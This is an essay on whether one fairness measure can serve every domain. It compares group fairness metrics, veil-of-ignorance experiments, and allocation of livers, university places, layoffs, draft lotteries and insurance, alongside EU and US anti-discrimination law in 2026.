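If every institution had to pass the same fairness test, a regulator could compare hospitals, universities and employers without linking anybody's records. Each institution would report one number, such as the selection rate of one group divided by that of another.

A single measure also makes it harder for institutions to pick a metric that suits them. The three main group fairness metrics rarely agree, so an institution that chooses its own can often find one it passes. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, compare choosing metrics to greenwashing, in which companies publish the environmental figures that make them look good. They argue that publishing every metric is not enough, because somebody still has to decide which results are acceptable. A regulator that fixed the measure in advance would take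 that decision away from institutions with a stake in the result.

However, the numbers are less comparable than they look. Suppose an employer keeps 95% of its white staff and 90% of its Black staff during layoffs. The ratio of these rates is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths rule, but Black staff lose their jobs at twice the rate of white staff. Even with one measure for everyone, the regulator would have to decide whether to compare how often each group receives a benefit or how often it bears a burden.

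### Choosing a principle behind a veil of ignorance

John Rawls made the most ambitious argument for universality. He asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would occupy in society. Nobody could choose a principle to favour themselves, so the choice should be fair to everyone. Rawls predicted that people would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total welfare.

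Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant joined a group of four whose members harvested trees for money and were randomly assigned to dense or sparse fields. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group, either "Collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Participants in the control half of the design knew their own field before choosing, while the others chose behind the veil of ignorance, without knowing theirs.

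| Study | People recruited | Change from the basic version | Odds of choosing to help the worst-off, veil against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | None | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | A real-time game | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Labels read only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant difference |

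Odds 2.6 times as high would turn an even chance into 72%. People who chose behind the veil to help the worst-off were also more likely to keep to that choice. After the round, the researchers assigned everyone a random field again and asked which principle they would now pick. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to lose by it, 66% kept to their choice if they had first made it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control condition. The veil made little difference among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now stood to lose by it (29% kept to their choice, compared with 33% in the control condition).

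In the first study, whether people behind the veil mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about half of the variation in what they chose, while their attitude to risk accounted for less than a tenth. This suggests that they were not simply insuring themselves against being assigned a bad field.

The experiment offered only two principles, although earlier studies had found support for a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum and maximisation above it. The participants lived in the United Kingdom. No participant had earned a good field or waited for one, so merit and length of service could not count. Participants in both conditions saw the same labels, so wording alone can't explain the earlier results. But judging by the fifth study, the veil seems to have little effect unless the labels say whom the assistant will help.

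Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show that one principle suits every domain. People who didn't know whether they would be patients or students could sensibly choose to allocate livers by need and medical school places by ability, because they would want both a liver if they were dying and a competent surgeon to transplant it. Rawls wrote his principles for the basic structure of society, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes that scholars disagree about whether private companies belong to it. The veil is a fair way to choose a principle, and a society could use it separately for each good.

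### The three tests in four domains

| | Demographic parity | Equal error rates | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livers, by need | Conflicts with need if one group is sicker | Nobody sees how transplanted patients would have done without one | Fits, if the score predicts the right thing |
| University places, by merit | Conflicts with merit if grades differ between groups | Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done | Fits selection by predicted success but not reward for past work |
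| Layoffs, by length of service | Conflicts with the rule if one group joined recently | No predicted outcome | No predicted outcome |
| Military service, by equal lottery | Met on average | No predicted outcome | No predicted outcome |

The stakes are clearest in liver allocation. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients waiting for a liver. Without a transplant, 40 patients in group 1 and 20 in group 2 will die within three months. There are 60 livers, and doctors know exactly which patients are urgent. In the table, selection counts as a yes-or-no score.

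| Rule | Livers for group 1 | Livers for group 2 | Urgent patients left without one | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sickest first | 40 | 20 | 0 | Equal error rates, calibration |
| Equal numbers, sickest first in each group | 30 | 30 | 10 | Demographic parity |
| Equal lottery | 30 | 30 | 42 | Demographic parity and equal error rates, on average |

Under demographic parity, ten urgent patients lose the livers they would otherwise have received, and ten patients who could have waited receive them instead. The lottery gives every patient the same 30% chance, regardless of urgency, so every group has the same selection rate and the same error rates. It does better than demographic parity on these two tests, but its results for patients are much worse. A regulator who relied on the two tests would not object to a programme that ignored illness altogether.

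Kuppler and colleagues make a similar point about job training. If employers discriminate against women, unemployed women may need more help than unemployed men. A system that satisfies parity by predicting equal need for both groups would hide the disadvantage that justifies helping women.

Calibration works better for allocating livers, because patients with the same score should face the same danger whatever their sex. That is partly why women now get extra points in the American formula. But a score can be calibrated for the wrong outcome. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a widely used American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was roughly calibrated for cost. But the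 Black patients were considerably sicker, because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting the gap would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

St George's medical school had the same problem. Its admissions software copied the selection panel's decisions so closely that it might have passed both of the tests that depend on an outcome. Only a comparison of selection rates would have pointed to the panel's prejudice. Demographic parity is therefore useful in admissions, even if it makes a poor target, because auditors can use a gap in selection rates to decide where to look.

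If a regulator required equal error rates for layoffs by length of service, it would first have to invent an outcome to predict, such as future performance. Employers would then have to defend their choices by how well they tracked performance, which would turn the seniority rule into a merit rule without anyone having decided to change it. Parity can at least be calculated, and German employers may use a form of it by dividing staff into age bands and taking a proportionate share of dismissals from each. They do this to keep a balanced workforce, since the points table alone would push most dismissals onto the young.

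A fair draft lottery meets demographic parity in expectation, but only by ignoring people's claims. A single draw can still select groups at unequal rates. If a board drafts 20 men out of 100 and ten of the 100 belong to a minority, there is about a one in ten chance that none of the ten will be drafted. The 1969 draw was badly mixed, so a man's chances depended on his month of birth, yet it could have passed a parity test by race. Error rates and calibration apply instead to the medical examination that decides who is fit to enter the draw.

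Parity may be the right target in some domains. *Fairness in Machine Learning* suggests airport security checks as an example, where searching one group more often damages social solidarity even if the groups differ in risk. Unlike a liver transplant, a search does not use up something that another person may have a stronger claim to.

### Deriving a measure from stated moral choices

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, offer a way to build a metric for a domain instead of picking one off the shelf. The designer has to make four choices:

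1. How much each possible result benefits or harms the person, which they call utility (U).
2. Which groups to compare (A).
3. Which feature, if any, gives some people a stronger claim than others (J).
4. What pattern makes the distribution just. It could be equality between groups, the best possible result for the worst-off group, extra weight for that group, or a minimum for every group.

If the pattern is equality, the test is that people with the same claim can expect the same benefit in either group:

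E(U | J = j, A = 0) = E(U | J = j, A = 1)

The usual fairness metrics are special cases, each of which depends on particular assumptions. Using demographic parity means assuming that selection is equally valuable to everybody and that nobody has a stronger claim to it. Requiring equal true positive rates for loans means assuming that only people who would repay have a claim, and ignoring the effect on those who default. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite simulations in which demographic parity in lending harmed the disadvantaged group because lenders made loans that people could not repay.

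Baumann and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients severe side effects. On their scale, a patient loses 0.4 of a healthy year in a year without treatment and 0.8 in a year with side effects. The drug is therefore worth taking only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Suppose minority patients are less likely to avoid them because researchers mostly tested the drug on other people. To equalise treatment rates, a hospital might have to treat minority patients who have only a 30% chance of avoiding side effects. Each of them would expect to lose 0.56 of a healthy year, compared with 0.4 without treatment. A hospital that aimed for the best result for the worst-off group would not treat them.

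In insurance, the method can lead to one of the standard metrics. *Fairness and Risk* (Baumann and Loi, 2023) considers private insurance that people buy for mutual advantage. Customers with similar risks share the cost of bad luck, and nobody has agreed to subsidise people with higher risks. On that assumption, each customer should pay for their own risk, and demographic parity is then wrong wherever groups differ in average risk.

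Equal error rates are also a poor test of car insurance premiums, because they would require men and women who had no accident to have paid the same on average. If more men than women are high-risk drivers, a larger share of the men without accidents will be high-risk drivers who were lucky. An insurer that priced every risk perfectly would have charged those men more, and so would fail the test. Insurance is meant to stop luck from deciding who pays, so it makes little sense to judge premiums by who happened to avoid an accident.

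The remaining measure, calibration, compares what members of each group pay with what they claim on average. If men who pay $500 a year claim an average of $570, and women who pay the same claim $430, the insurer is overcharging the women. An insurer can check this from its own records, but it can't check any one person's true risk that way. The check can miss biases that cancel out within a group, and it may miss a real difference if the sample is small.

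The conclusion applies only where its assumption holds. Many countries want healthy people to subsidise sick ones, so they either require health insurers to charge everyone the same or pay for care out of taxes. Similarly, the European Union has barred insurers since December 2012 from charging women and men different premiums. If men cost insurers $600 a year on average and women $400, a common premium of $500 satisfies demographic parity but not calibration. Baumann and Loi report that premiums rose for everyone after the change. That is a drawback of the rule, but it does not show that the subsidy is unfair.

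A framework like this could let regulators use the same form of fairness principle in every domain while varying its content. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose something similar for models that generate text or images. Under their framework, people with equal claims should have equal prospects, regardless of morally irrelevant traits. They leave open whether those claims rest on need, rights or merit, and suggest that domain experts and the affected communities discuss the question.

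The danger lies in the third of Baumann and colleagues' choices, which lets an institution define what gives people a claim. If an employer declares that only length of service does, a seniority rule passes automatically, because two people hired on the same day get the same treatment. An admissions office could pass in the same way by declaring "character" to be the source of a claim. Baumann and Loi notice a similar problem in insurance, where comparing customers who look identical to the insurer will always show identical premiums. An institution can therefore write into its definition the special pleading that a universal measure was meant to prevent. But the framework requires the institution to put that definition in writing, so outsiders can dispute it.

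### A common floor with domain rules above it

A middle position is to require a few things of every institution and leave the allocation principle to the domain. Zuiderveen Borgesius makes the legal case for this in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025, first published in 2020), arguing that the ban on discrimination should hold everywhere but that new rules for algorithms should be written sector by sector. He points out that countries regulated the industrial revolution through separate laws on workplace safety, consumer protection and the environment, rather than a single statute.

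For each sector, he would ask what the existing rules are for, what risks algorithms bring, and whether those risks defeat the purpose of the rules. A false positive in criminal justice can send an innocent person to jail, while one in advertising usually just shows someone an irrelevant ad. Pooling risk matters in insurance but in few other sectors.

The floor needs careful wording, because a blanket ban on using group characteristics would also remove helpful adjustments, such as the extra points for women in the liver score. European law on indirect discrimination is more flexible. If a neutral rule disadvantages one protected group much more than others, the institution must show that the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. The institution then has to explain a gap between groups rather than automatically correct it, and it can use the domain's own principle to do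 so. A liver programme can cite urgency, for example, but Yale could not have given a justification it was willing to state publicly.

This works only if somebody notices the gap. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that someone refused a loan on a bank's website cannot see whether the site refuses more women than men. Data protection law makes the gap harder to detect because it restricts the collection of sensitive data that auditors need, such as ethnicity. The standard for justifying a gap is also so vague that institutions often can't tell in advance whether they comply. Some unfairness isn't covered. For example, charging poor neighbourhoods more for home insurance may not disadvantage any protected group.

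The minimum standard should also include a right to reasons, though what counts as a reason depends on the allocation rule. A patient can ask for the figures behind a score, and a worker can ask for the ranked list. Someone who loses a lottery can be told only the result of the draw, so a right to inspect how officials ran it is more useful. Statisticians could expose the faults of the 1969 draft lottery because its results and method were public.

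### European and American law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to this structure. It lists "high-risk" uses by sector, including educational admissions and grading, hiring and dismissal, eligibility for essential public benefits and services (including healthcare), credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, and emergency triage. Developers must check their data for biases, and the Act lets them process sensitive data to do so under strict conditions. Organisations that use the systems must arrange human oversight. The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or an allocation principle for any listed use, so it leaves German employers free to keep weighing age and Dutch universities to keep weighing grades.

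These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. People ranked by such systems before then have to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection law.

The Act also covers the cases in this comparison unevenly. It excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only carry out rules written by people. A computerised draft lottery or a German points table would probably not meet that definition, but a model that predicted which workers would perform best would. The list does not name organ allocation, though some allocation systems might count as deciding access to public healthcare or as medical devices. A badly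 chosen points table can do as much harm as a badly trained model, so a minimum standard that depends on the technology will miss some harmful systems.

In the United States, the closest thing to a minimum fairness standard across domains has been disparate impact law, which covers neutral rules that harm one group more than others. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", that told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The order argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid unequal results. That is a real risk if employers treat parity as a target, but the objection is weaker when a gap is used as a reason to investigate. If gaps didn't prompt investigations, a system like the one at St George's could run for years unless somebody found evidence of intent.

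An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so rejected job applicants can still sue under the disparate impact provision that Congress wrote into employment law in 1991, although length-of-service rules remain exempt. For universities and hospitals that receive federal money, the main federal law on race discrimination is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Individuals have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI regulations since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. Only the government could enforce the disparate impact rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed them from its own Title VI regulations. Some states go further than federal law. Illinois, for example, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

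An American who suspects an algorithm is biased therefore has a better chance of challenging it over a job than over a place at university or on a transplant list. This difference comes from who has the right to sue under each statute, not from the nature of jobs, degrees or kidneys, so it is a poor example of the variation that Walzer or Zuiderveen Borgesius would defend.

### Who chooses the rule, and how people can contest it

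An institution knows its own field best, but it also benefits from choosing a rule that is convenient for itself. How much say it should have over the rule depends partly on whether people can avoid the institution. Nobody can decline conscription or find another supplier of donor livers, so there is a strong case for a legislature or public body to set those rules openly. Universities can reasonably have more freedom, because a rejected applicant can try another university that values different things. This argument weakens if universities all buy the same admissions software. Workers can bargain over layoff rules before anybody knows whose job is at risk, though senior workers already know that a seniority rule would favor them.

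An institution can get some of the effect of a veil of ignorance by publishing a rule before it sees the candidates, because the rule is then harder to tailor to a favourite. The American lung network followed a version of this approach when it drew on choices between hypothetical patients to set its 2023 weights. It did not do so in its later emergency change, because the new weights applied to patients already on the list.

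Software suppliers have the weakest claim to choose fairness principles. Yet a supplier that sets a default threshold or a fairness constraint may unknowingly decide how a hospital weighs need against benefit. An institution that buys a system can require the supplier to list these settings before approving each one.

People can dispute two things about a rule once it is in place, and each kind of dispute needs a different remedy. Someone who thinks an institution misapplied the rule needs access to the data and a person with the power to change the result. European data protection law partly provides this. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract to make a fully automated decision with serious effects, the person concerned can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted in 2020 that this would cover decisions by a bank clerk who follows a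 computer's recommendation. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in many high-risk decisions.

None of this helps much when the rule itself is the problem. A young British liver patient could have had her score checked by hand and found it correct, because the five-year limit was part of the formula. To contest the limit, she would have needed to know it existed, see how other young patients had fared, and find a body that could change it. Patients' groups and unions are better placed than individuals to do this, if they can get the evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests extending freedom-of-information laws to the code of public systems, and perhaps requiring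 private organisations to disclose some information to researchers. He adds that people often learn little from code alone until they see how a system treats real cases, so the most useful disclosure may be a regular count of who applied, who was refused and how they fared afterwards.
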